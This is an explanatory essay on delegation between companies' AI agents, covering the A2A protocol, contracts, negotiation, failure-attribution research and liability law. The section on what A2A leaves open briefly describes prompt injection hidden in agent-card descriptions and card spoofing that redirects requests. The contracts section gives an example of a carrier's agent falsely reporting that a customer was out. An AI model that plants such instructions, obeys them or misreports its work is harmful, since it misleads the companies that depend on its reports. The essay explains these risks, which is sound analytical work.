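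### Where the orchestrator's authority stops

The orchestrator that builds the shop's order screen can tell the server subagent to send orders in pages. It can also read the subagent's files and replace it if the work is bad. The shop's own agent has no such power over a carrier's agent. When the shop needs a parcel delivered, its agent can only ask, offer to pay, or go to another carrier. Nobody has authority over both agents, so if the two companies disagree about whether a parcel arrived late, the dispute goes to people and perhaps to a court.

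The carrier also has good reasons to keep its context private. Competitors could use its routes, spare capacity and prices for other customers, and some of the data belong to those customers. An orchestrator would therefore not have access to this information, even with an unlimited context window.

Each agent is also supposed to favour the company it works for. In the two-division model, managers who favour their own division this strongly need a headquarters when their decisions have to fit closely together. Two separate companies have no shared headquarters and rely instead on prices and contracts, which the model leaves out.

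In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability for the result, as well as splitting up the task. They think most of today's agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents act for many people, companies and other agents, whose objectives the delegator may not know.

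### Calling a tool or hiring an agent

A2A is often confused with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which came from Anthropic and connects an agent to tools and data. If the carrier offered its services through MCP, it would publish functions such as "get a quote" and "book a collection", and the shop's agent would choose which to call and in what order. Under A2A, the shop's agent describes the delivery it wants, and the carrier's agent works out how to arrange it. The carrier's agent may use MCP to call a route planner, but the shop's agent doesn't see that.

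Xian and colleagues point out that when a provider's own agent operates its tools, the customer's agent no longer has to understand and compare every function, so it can use a less capable model. However, the provider can also use this arrangement to share as little information as possible.

A common protocol also saves programming. Connecting 20 shops to 10 carriers could take up to 200 separate connections without one, but if they share a protocol, each of the 30 companies only needs to add support for it once.

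### One delivery, step by step

In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that requests work is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server, or remote agent. Here the shop's agent is the client, and it first fetches the carrier's agent card, a structured file at a fixed location on the carrier's website. The card gives the carrier's name, the addresses where its agent accepts requests, the ways a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills. One listed skill might be next-day parcel delivery, and its entry would include example requests and the data formats it accepts.

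The shop's agent picks the first connection on the card that it supports and authenticates, for instance with an access token for the shop's account. It then sends a message with a sentence of instructions and structured data on the parcel's size and the two addresses. The carrier's agent can answer a simple question directly, such as whether the carrier serves a certain town, but for a delivery it creates a task with its own identifier.

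By default, the shop's agent then waits until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that waiting is sensible for an answer that takes five seconds, but not for a twenty-minute job or a two-day delivery. The shop's agent can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task afterwards by checking the status at intervals, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the carrier an address to notify.

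The task moves from "submitted" to "working". If the carrier's agent then learns that the customer's street is closed to vans, it can set the task to "input required" and ask whether a collection point would do. Or, if a bicycle courier could reach the house for an extra £4, the carrier's agent can set the task to "authorization required" and ask for approval. The shop's agent can agree, negotiate or refuse. If the shop's agent is working on a task for the customer's agent, it can pause that task too and pass the request to the customer's agent.

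When the parcel arrives, the carrier's agent returns an artifact, such as a photograph of the parcel on the doorstep, and marks the task "completed". A task can also end as "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". Once a task has ended, it accepts no more messages, so a complaint about a broken vase needs a new task. A shared context identifier can link the new task to the old one.

The shop's agent can also ask to cancel the delivery, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. The parcel may already be on the van, and only the carrier can call the van back. Once the shop's agent assigns the task, it no longer controls how the carrier does it or whether the delivery can be stopped.

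| | Shop's agent | Carrier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The carrier's card, the task's status, questions, the final artifact | The request, the parcel data, the shop's credentials and answers |
| Cannot see | The carrier's model, reasoning, tools, spare capacity and other customers | The shop's highest acceptable price, rival quotes and other tasks |

### What A2A leaves open

A signature on the agent card proves that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it, but not that the holder is a reliable carrier, or a carrier at all. Ghumare describes two attacks on cards. In one, an attacker copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions, and these enter the client's context when its model reads them.

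A2A also doesn't define what a skill means. Two carriers can both list "next-day delivery" when one means by noon and the other means by midnight. The shop's agent has to interpret the text or ask, which can cause another mismatch like the one between pounds and pence.

The specification's rules on permissions are also incomplete. It deliberately leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents. Ghumare notes that it does forbid an agent to assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. But if the shop's agent approves £4 for a bicycle courier, the two companies still have to settle whether the approval holds when the courier sets out a day late, and how the shop can withdraw it. AGNTCY argues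 for permissions that cover a task rather than an agent, because an agent with a legitimate goal may find an illegitimate way to reach it.

Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose access token a request carries when it reaches the last system after passing through several agents. For example, if the carrier's agent forwards the shop's request to a warehouse with the carrier's own token, the warehouse may release goods that the carrier is allowed to collect but the shop is not.

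These gaps can cause trouble even within one company. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the cloud data company Eon describes putting three of its own assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. It found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person who asked a question, or enough information about an answer's sources for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A over writing a separate interface for each agent.

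The carrier's agent also reports the task's status, so "completed" means only that the carrier claims to have delivered the parcel. Unless the shop can check this, it has to rely on the carrier's word. A2A has no task state for a result that the client disputes, and it doesn't handle payments, so the shop can't withhold one through the protocol. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on payment authorization in a separate layer that runs alongside A2A.

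### Delegation contracts

A contract can make an honest report pay. Suppose the carrier saves £3 whenever it falsely reports that the customer was not at home. If the shop checks a share q of such reports, every check reveals the truth, and each false report that it finds costs the carrier F, the carrier gains nothing by lying as long as

qF ≥ 3

If the shop can only withhold the £6 delivery fee, it has to check at least half the reports. With a penalty of £30, checking one in ten is enough. The loss of future business also counts towards the penalty F, so a regular customer can check fewer reports than a stranger.

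How well agents from different companies can work together depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result, whether mistakes are reversible, and how much sensitive context the worker needs. An untrusted agent can write code that must come with a formal proof, because a program can check the proof, but it is not suited to open-ended research, which takes an expert's time to check. An agent needs stricter limits on its authority when it takes irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than when it writes a draft that a person can delete.

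Some agents already sell services on such terms. In *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the directory APIs.io, the marketplace Macaroon Network describes listings that each include a test, and payment goes through only if the result passes. Such a test could check that a file has the right format or that a program runs. A test that a parcel arrived dry, on time and at the right house would be harder to write.

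A contract with an AI agent may also be incomplete, as contracts between people are. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare an agent's designer to an employer who cannot write down what to do in every situation. Even a carefully specified reward leaves some cases uncovered. When companies trade through agents, both the contract between the companies and each agent's instructions have gaps.

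Long chains of delegation make these gaps worse. If the shop's agent hires the carrier's agent, which hires a courier's agent, each may carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organization theory for the range of orders that a subordinate follows without question. When an instruction is permissible but ambiguous, they want agents to question the delegator or ask a person. These checks would slow the chain down, and the courier's agent can notice a mistake only if it knows something about the original purpose.

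Agents also have to agree on a price before they have a contract to enforce. Suppose a delivery is worth £10 to the shop and costs the carrier £6. Agents that split the £4 gain equally would settle on £8. If the shop instructs its agent to act as though the delivery were worth only £7, the price falls to £6.50. If the carrier instead instructs its agent to act as though its cost were £9, the price rises to £9.50. But if both companies do this, the shop's agent will pay at most £7 and the carrier's agent will accept no less than £9, so they make no deal and the companies lose the £4 gain.

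Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents could make such a race to the bottom easier, because a company may be able to choose an agent's preferences quite freely but has limited choice over a human negotiator's temperament. They also cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which some AI agents negotiated much better deals than others, so a company with a weak negotiating agent could lose out even if no agent lies.

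In theory, software agents can make commitments that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs able to read each other's code can both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so neither player can gain by switching to a program that betrays the other. But A2A assumes that each agent hides its workings, so companies would need some other way to disclose and verify their agents' code. Even then, the behaviour of an agent built on a language model is hard to predict from its code and parameters.

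### Why some work stays inside one company

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets can coordinate people through prices. He answered that using a market takes effort, because someone has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A company avoids some of this effort by directing its own staff, but directing them becomes harder as the company grows. Coase therefore expected a company to expand until organizing one more transaction internally cost as much as carrying it out on the market.

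Oliver Williamson, whose model of control loss appeared earlier, later worked out which transactions a firm should handle itself, based on how often they recur, how uncertain they are, and how much either side must invest in things useful only with its current partner. If the shop spends £20,000 converting its packing line to fit only one carrier's containers, that carrier can raise its charges by almost £20,000 in total before the shop would save money by converting the line again for another carrier. The shop can't prevent this entirely by contract, because no contract covers every excuse the carrier might give for a higher price. A shop that owns its vans avoids this problem because one manager has authority over both packing and driving.

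A2A makes it easier to find and connect to other companies, and the software that links the shop to one carrier can also link it to the next. This favours buying services outside. But A2A does nothing about the packing line, and AI can also make a company's internal work easier to direct. Coase noted that most inventions affect both the cost of buying outside and the cost of organising work internally, so their effect on company size depends on which falls further. Hadfield and Koh treat the effect of AI agents on company size as an open question.

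Tomašev and colleagues apply this reasoning to a single agent, which can do a task itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways to deliver a parcel. The last three columns show the basic cost plus the expected loss, which is the parcel's value multiplied by the chance that it disappears.

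| Who delivers | Fee and checks | Chance of loss | £10 parcel | £50 parcel | £500 parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own van | £9.00 | 0.5% | £9.05 | £9.25 | £11.50 |
| A trusted carrier | £6.50 | 2% | £6.70 | £7.50 | £16.50 |
| A new carrier | £5.50 | 8% | £6.30 | £9.50 | £45.50 |

The new carrier is the best choice for a £10 parcel, the trusted carrier for a £50 parcel and the shop's own van for a £500 parcel. If the carriers reliably compensated the shop for every loss and kept the same fees, the new carrier would cost £5.50 whatever the parcel was worth, and the shop would have no reason to run a van. Better remedies for losses could therefore move more work outside the company than a better message format would.

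### Who governs the protocols, and who uses them

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, in June 2025. Two months later IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a potential rival, merged into A2A. Version 1.0 of A2A came out on 12 March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that A2A moved on 17 August to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. A2A and MCP remain separate protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organizations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

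PyTorchKR's *A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, lists eight companies on A2A's steering committee: Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. They govern the specification, but no company runs a central service that A2A messages must pass through. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) gives 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with version 1.1 close to release.

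The protocol's supporters describe rapid adoption, but backing a standard is much easier than sending work through it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says that more than 150 organizations back the protocol, that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services, and that companies use it in supply chains and finance. In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (September 2026), Dougherty, a developer who recommends A2A, wrote that it "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced multi-agent workflows still ran on a single machine.

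Published agent cards give a rough measure of adoption. The APIs.io catalogue lists 421 software service providers that publish one. It rates 258 of the cards as fully conformant to version 1.0, and concludes that the format is fragmenting faster than it is spreading. The provider count is more reliable than the conformance count, because the catalogue marks cards down for using "supportedInterfaces", the correct field name in version 1.0, and ten of the first 14 cards it rates as conformant declare the older version 0.3.

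Many of the cards also list little work that another agent could delegate. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most of the companies he had examined publish a generic card from the service that hosts their documentation. Its only skill is directing other agents to that documentation. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception. A count of cards therefore overstates how many companies have an agent to which another company could delegate work.

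### Peer-to-peer messages around a hub

A2A's supporters describe it both as a way for agents to collaborate as peers and as a "horizontal orchestration layer". The second description fits a single exchange better, because the client assigns a task and the remote agent carries it out. As in Smith's Contract Net, though, an agent can assign work in one task and carry out work in the next, so the protocol allows a network of equals without requiring one.

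Suppose the shop's agent orders a vase from a supplier, has a second company wrap it, and books the carrier. All three companies send their reports to the shop's agent and may never contact one another, so the messages form the same star as in an orchestrated system. The shop has a central view of the order but shares authority over it, because its agent decides what to buy and when, while each of the other companies decides whether to accept its job and how to do it.

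Large software platforms can also act as hubs for many companies. When Google gave A2A away in 2025, Salesforce said the standard would help its own agent platform "orchestrate solutions from disconnected systems". A company that runs all its outside agents through one such platform would be using a peer-to-peer protocol with the platform as the hub.

A hub can also have influence without assigning tasks. A2A has no standard registry, so an agent that doesn't know a carrier needs a catalogue to find one. If most shops' agents search the same catalogue, its owner can decide which carriers they find first. Another example is agentgateway, which Trent describes as a program that can sit between agents and apply a company's rules to their messages. A catalogue or a gateway could collect much of the information an orchestrator has, although neither would decide how to deliver a parcel.

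According to Rijo, the reference agents built by IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry body, mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries. Much of the trade between agents for buyers and sellers of advertising space would then consist of one agent calling another company's functions, even though such agents are an obvious case for peer-to-peer negotiation.

So far, there is more evidence that the available standards have changed than that agents coordinate differently. Counts of members, cards and downloads don't show how many tasks cross company boundaries, or whether a hub assigned them. A designer can find the hub in a particular system by considering what would happen if each agent in turn stopped. In the vase order, the hub is the shop's agent. It can hire another carrier if the carrier's agent stops, but if it stops itself, the supplier and the carrier may each finish their own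 task without knowing that the vase was meant to arrive before a birthday.

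## Finding who is responsible for a failure

If the vase arrives after the birthday, the shop wants to know which step went wrong and which agent to correct, and the customer wants to know who will pay. The agent that took the decisive step may have followed its instructions exactly, and the company that pays may have made no mistake. An orchestrated system usually keeps one ordered record and is run by one company, but people may still disagree about what caused the failure.

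### Which step caused the failure

Researchers studying failure attribution usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Correcting this step leaves earlier steps unchanged, but later steps may change in response.

The wrong price on the shop's order screen shows how much depends on what counts as a mistake. Four steps led to it:

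1. The orchestrator assigned the two halves without specifying a unit for prices.
2. The server subagent used pence and reported only that its tests passed.
3. The client subagent assumed pounds and tested its screen on made-up orders.
4. The orchestrator joined the halves without placing a test order.

A correction at any of these steps could have kept the £1,250 price off the customer's screen. If an orchestrator ought to specify units, its assignment is the decisive error. If it couldn't be expected to think of units, the decisive error is the server's incomplete report. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule, under which a mistake isn't decisive as long as an agent whose job is to catch it still can. Under that rule, the decisive error is at step 4 if checking the finished screen was the orchestrator's job.

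Experts disagree about real failures too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they thought caused each of 289 failures, and their answers differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper concludes that one failure can have several valid attributions, so a method that disagrees with a benchmark's single label is not always wrong.

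The labels may also point to steps that come too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that faults often entered before the step that people had labeled decisive. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. AI tools annotated the failures in that study, so its labels need checking too.

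### How often automated methods find it

Research on automated attribution started from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times in a run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

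*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores of 2026. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and has a model choose the decisive step. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The method correctly chose step 16.

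The table compares this method with a single prompt that shows a model the whole log. Both used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Single prompt: agent / step | DeFA: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 62.5% / 17.9% | 72.3% / 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 67.4% / 69.7% | 85.4% / 80.3% |

The agent scores in the second row cover only the 89 runs from multi-agent frameworks that the benchmark scores for this.

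*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its developers made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026) adds that they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known. Even the single prompt found the step in 69.7 per cent of these runs, compared with 17.9 per cent on Who&When, so injected errors seem much easier to find than ordinary ones. A developer whose system fails in normal use should therefore expect results closer to the first row, where the best method missed the exact step almost half the time.

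Many methods confuse the agent that introduced an error with those that passed it on. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a run in which a program correctly named Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. Their method checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully at selected handoffs. Adding these checks to a map of who used whose information raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where they tested this.

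### What reading a log cannot establish

Who&When records agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's instructions, the messages in its context and the system's design. Given only the outputs, their method identified the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. With the full records, these figures rose to 66 and 30 per cent.

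Even a full record covers only one run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. For instance, a missing check may look like the cause even though successful runs often lack it too. They want researchers to restore the system to a saved point partway through the run, change only the history that the agent sees (for instance, by correcting the suspected mistake), and let the agent continue. Chen and colleagues used a related method, re-running the system from suspected steps, which raised step accuracy from 30 to 33 per cent.

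One replay is rarely enough, because language models respond partly at random. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical inputs. Suppose the shop's system succeeds in 9 of 10 replays with a corrected assignment and in 3 of 10 without the correction. The correction then raises the success rate by about 60 percentage points, but a single successful replay would prove little, since the system sometimes succeeds without the correction.

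The restored state must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in a simulation where tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, continuations from apparently identical snapshots differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases. At 20 per cent, they differed in 20 of 24. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position. Once the researchers saved that too, every continuation matched.

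Replaying a failure is easier when the system has one owner. The shop can copy its own code, restart both subagents and repeat the job as often as it likes, but it cannot restart the carrier's agent, and nobody can repeat a parcel's delivery.

### One record or several logs

An orchestrator handles every message between subagents, so its log records those messages in a single order. Peers each keep their own log, and their machines' clocks may disagree. If the client agent's clock runs five minutes slow, sorting all the entries by time can make it look as if the client agent wrote its code before the server agent announced the price format, even though it wrote the code after receiving the announcement.

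The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published the standard remedy, a rule for ordering events, in 1978. One event comes before another if the same machine did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such links connects them. If no chain connects two events, neither can have influenced the other.

Programs can track this order with vector clocks. Each agent keeps a counter for every agent in the system and adds one to its own counter at each event. It attaches all its counters to every message. If any of the receiver's counters is lower than the matching counter in the message, the receiver raises it to that value. The receiver then adds one to its own counter.

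| Event | Server's counter | Client's counter |
|---|---|---|
| The server chooses pence | 1 | 0 |
| The client chooses pounds | 0 | 1 |
| The server sends "prices are in pence" | 2 | 0 |
| The client receives the message | 2 | 2 |
| The client submits code that assumes pounds | 2 | 3 |

An event comes before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. Neither of the two choices, (1, 0) and (0, 1), comes before the other, so the client chose pounds without knowing about the choice of pence. But the message, (2, 0), comes before the client's submission, (2, 3), so by then the client had the right information and failed to use it. This fault is different from lacking the information and has a different remedy.

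Vector clocks work only if the agents log every channel, including shared files. A message can reach the client's software without entering the model's context, so the log should record what each model read. When agents belong to different companies, each company must agree to hand over its log. A2A's task records show what passed between two companies' agents but not why either agent acted as it did.

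Some evidence suggests that failures are easier to trace in orchestrated systems. Guo and colleagues' method found the step with an injected error in 80.9 per cent of runs of Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, compared with 65.4 per cent in MetaGPT, where agents work in sequence, and 56.6 per cent in DyLAN, where they debate. The systems also differ in their agents and the length of their runs, so structure may not be the reason. The same method found only 31.0 per cent of the steps responsible for ordinary failures in a system based on Magentic-One, so whether the error was injected or arose naturally mattered more than the architecture did. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that earlier surveys have hardly examined how a team's structure affects which failures people can observe and attribute.

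An orchestrator's mistakes can be especially hard to find. In Chen and colleagues' collection, orchestrators and planners caused 18 to 29 per cent of failures, depending on the system. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occurred in the early steps, when the orchestrator planned the work. The method located 8 per cent of the errors in the first third of the runs but 52 per cent of those in the last third, probably because a bad plan often does no visible damage until much later.

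A complete record can therefore still lead someone to blame the wrong agent. In the shop's log, the first visible mistake about cancelled orders is in the server subagent's code, which leaves them out. But the server subagent followed its assignment, and the orchestrator had read the owner's request and failed to pass it on. To see this, an investigator has to compare each assignment with both the original request and the work that came back. A developer whom Yan and colleagues interviewed stressed that such tools should record task assignments systematically.

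### Which agent to correct

The agent that made the decisive error is not always the best one to change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct version before each one, but 36.5 per cent when agents inherited the results of earlier fixes. If an agent fails because earlier fixes damaged the code, retraining that agent would not repair the damage. The task itself may also be faulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) found that a judge that could run code and tests agreed with people about whether an agent or the task was at fault almost as well as people agreed with one another. Weaker judges blamed the task too often.

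Deng and colleagues tested whether their method's diagnoses improved later work. They gave the diagnoses to a program that rewrites agents' instructions after failures. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program worked without the diagnoses.

Correcting an agent that belongs to another company usually means changing what that company earns. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 why this is difficult when people can see only the team's joint result. Suppose one company supplies the server subagent and another the client subagent, and they split the order screen's earnings equally. An extra round of server tests would cost the first company £60 and raise the shared earnings by £100. The company would receive only £50 of that, so it skips the tests, and the two companies together are £40 worse off.

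Unequal shares don't solve the problem. A company takes every worthwhile measure only if it receives all of the resulting gain, and two companies can't both receive all of it. Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the companies divide the whole sum between them. An outsider could pay both companies in full if the screen meets a target and keep the money if it doesn't, so that either company's negligence could cost it its whole fee. Because the outsider would gain from a failure, it must have no way to cause one.

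This limit does not apply to subagents that one developer trains together. A training reward is a number rather than a sum of money, so every agent can receive the full amount instead of a share. Crediting each agent with its own contribution still reduces noise in training.

Failure attribution could help when agents belong to different companies, because it provides information beyond their joint result. If a reliable log shows whose agent skipped the tests, the contract can penalize that company alone. Current methods are not reliable enough to assign penalties automatically. Even at the 72.3 per cent agent accuracy in the first row of the table, more than a quarter of the penalties would fall on the wrong agent's owner.

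### When two mistakes cause harm only together

Some failures have no single decisive agent. Suppose the client subagent resends a payment whenever the connection is slow, and the server subagent fails to reject duplicates. Customers pay twice, and the refunds and complaints cost the shop £1,000. If either subagent had done its part correctly, nobody would have paid twice.

Under the definition of the decisive error, whichever subagent wrote its code first is responsible for the whole failure. If the shop instead holds each subagent responsible for the amount that correcting it would have saved, each is responsible for £1,000, which adds up to £2,000 for a loss of £1,000.

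The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids counting the loss twice. Let v(T) be the loss when only the agents in group T make their mistakes. Agent i's share, with n agents in all, is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every group T that does not include i. This is the average amount that agent i's mistake adds to the loss when the mistakes appear one at a time, over every possible order. In the payment example, each mistake adds nothing if it comes first and £1,000 if it comes second, so each subagent's share is £500.

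Suppose the repeated requests also overload the server and cost £200 even when the server rejects the duplicates. The total is still £1,000 if both make their mistakes. The client's mistake now adds £200 if it comes first and £1,000 if it comes second, an average of £600. The server's mistake adds £0 if it comes first and £800 if it comes second, an average of £400.

These shares divide the loss but do not determine which subagent the shop should change. If rejecting duplicates takes ten lines of code, the shop should fix the server even though its share is smaller. If neither assignment mentioned slow connections, the orchestrator's instructions also need correcting.

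Calculating Shapley values also requires knowing the loss for every combination of mistakes. *POIROT* (2026) studies a simulated medical team with seven components that may share the blame, including hardware and a human. These seven form 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and twenty would form more than a million. A developer can estimate the shares by sampling the possible orders, but each sample needs replays in which some agents act correctly and others don't. Companies that can't restart one another's agents would have to agree on the figures instead.

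### Which company must answer

Legal responsibility for compensating an injured party falls on a person or an organization, not an AI agent. In a 2024 case in British Columbia, Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, without needing to know which part of the software had made the mistake.

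If a single company runs the whole system, a customer with a complaint can go to that company, whether the system is an orchestrator with ten subagents or ten agents working as peers.

Agency law covers people and companies that act on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not a legal agent. The company that supplies the software can be one, however. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday on the theory that its screening software did part of employers' hiring for them. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

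Contracts often give a customer one company to deal with even when several companies' agents worked as peers. In the vase order, the customer bought from the shop. Under consumer law in the EU and Britain, the shop generally bears the risk until the vase reaches the customer, so the customer doesn't have to find out whose agent lost it. The shop and the carrier then need the logs to settle the loss between themselves.

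Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute involving two companies' programs in 2020. After a fault on the Quoine exchange, B2C2's trading program sold cryptocurrency to other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the trading program's programmer had known and intended. That approach suited a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be harder to apply to a language model, whose developers often can't predict what it will do in a particular negotiation.

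Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without having a contract with it. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends these rules to software, including AI. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. For example, a company might sell a heating assistant under its own brand with another company's scheduling agent built in. If a defect in the scheduling agent overheats a boiler and injures someone, both companies can be liable, and the injured person can claim the whole loss from either.

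The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company that keeps poor logs of its agents may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

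The directive does not cover most of the losses in the shop example. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press article, notes that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It adds that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses from its AI agent. A customer who paid twice for a vase would have to rely on the contract or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

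All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that three countries had finished and twelve more had draft laws. A directive takes effect between private parties through national law, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to use the older rules for now.

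The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's negligence with an AI system caused harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

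### Clearer responsibility or only more of it in one place

A central orchestrator makes it clearer who pays for a failure only if the company that runs it accepts liability for the agents it directs. A platform could coordinate agents from fifty companies and state in its terms that each company is liable for its own agents. The platform would then direct the work while the other companies bore the losses. Conversely, a shop that promises refunds gives customers one company to turn to, even if the agents handling the order all coordinate as peers.

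A hub also concentrates the evidence. The company that owns the only complete record has an interest in interpreting it in its own favour, for example by blaming a supplier's subagent for a failure caused by a bad assignment. Two companies that each keep a log of the same messages can check one another. If both sign every message, each can prove it if the other later changes what it sent. Separate logs take more work to combine but may be more trustworthy in a dispute.

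The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. A supervisor who approves an orchestrator's summaries is in this position if the summaries leave out what went wrong. The supervisor can be blamed for approving them, even though the approval doesn't show that the supervisor could have prevented the failure.

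Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At agreed points, an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, the agent's company takes on the liability. For instance, the carrier's agent might have to do one or the other before it hands a £500 vase to a courier the shop has never heard of. The companies would then know before the vase left the warehouse which of them would pay if it broke, even if nobody ever found out how it happened.
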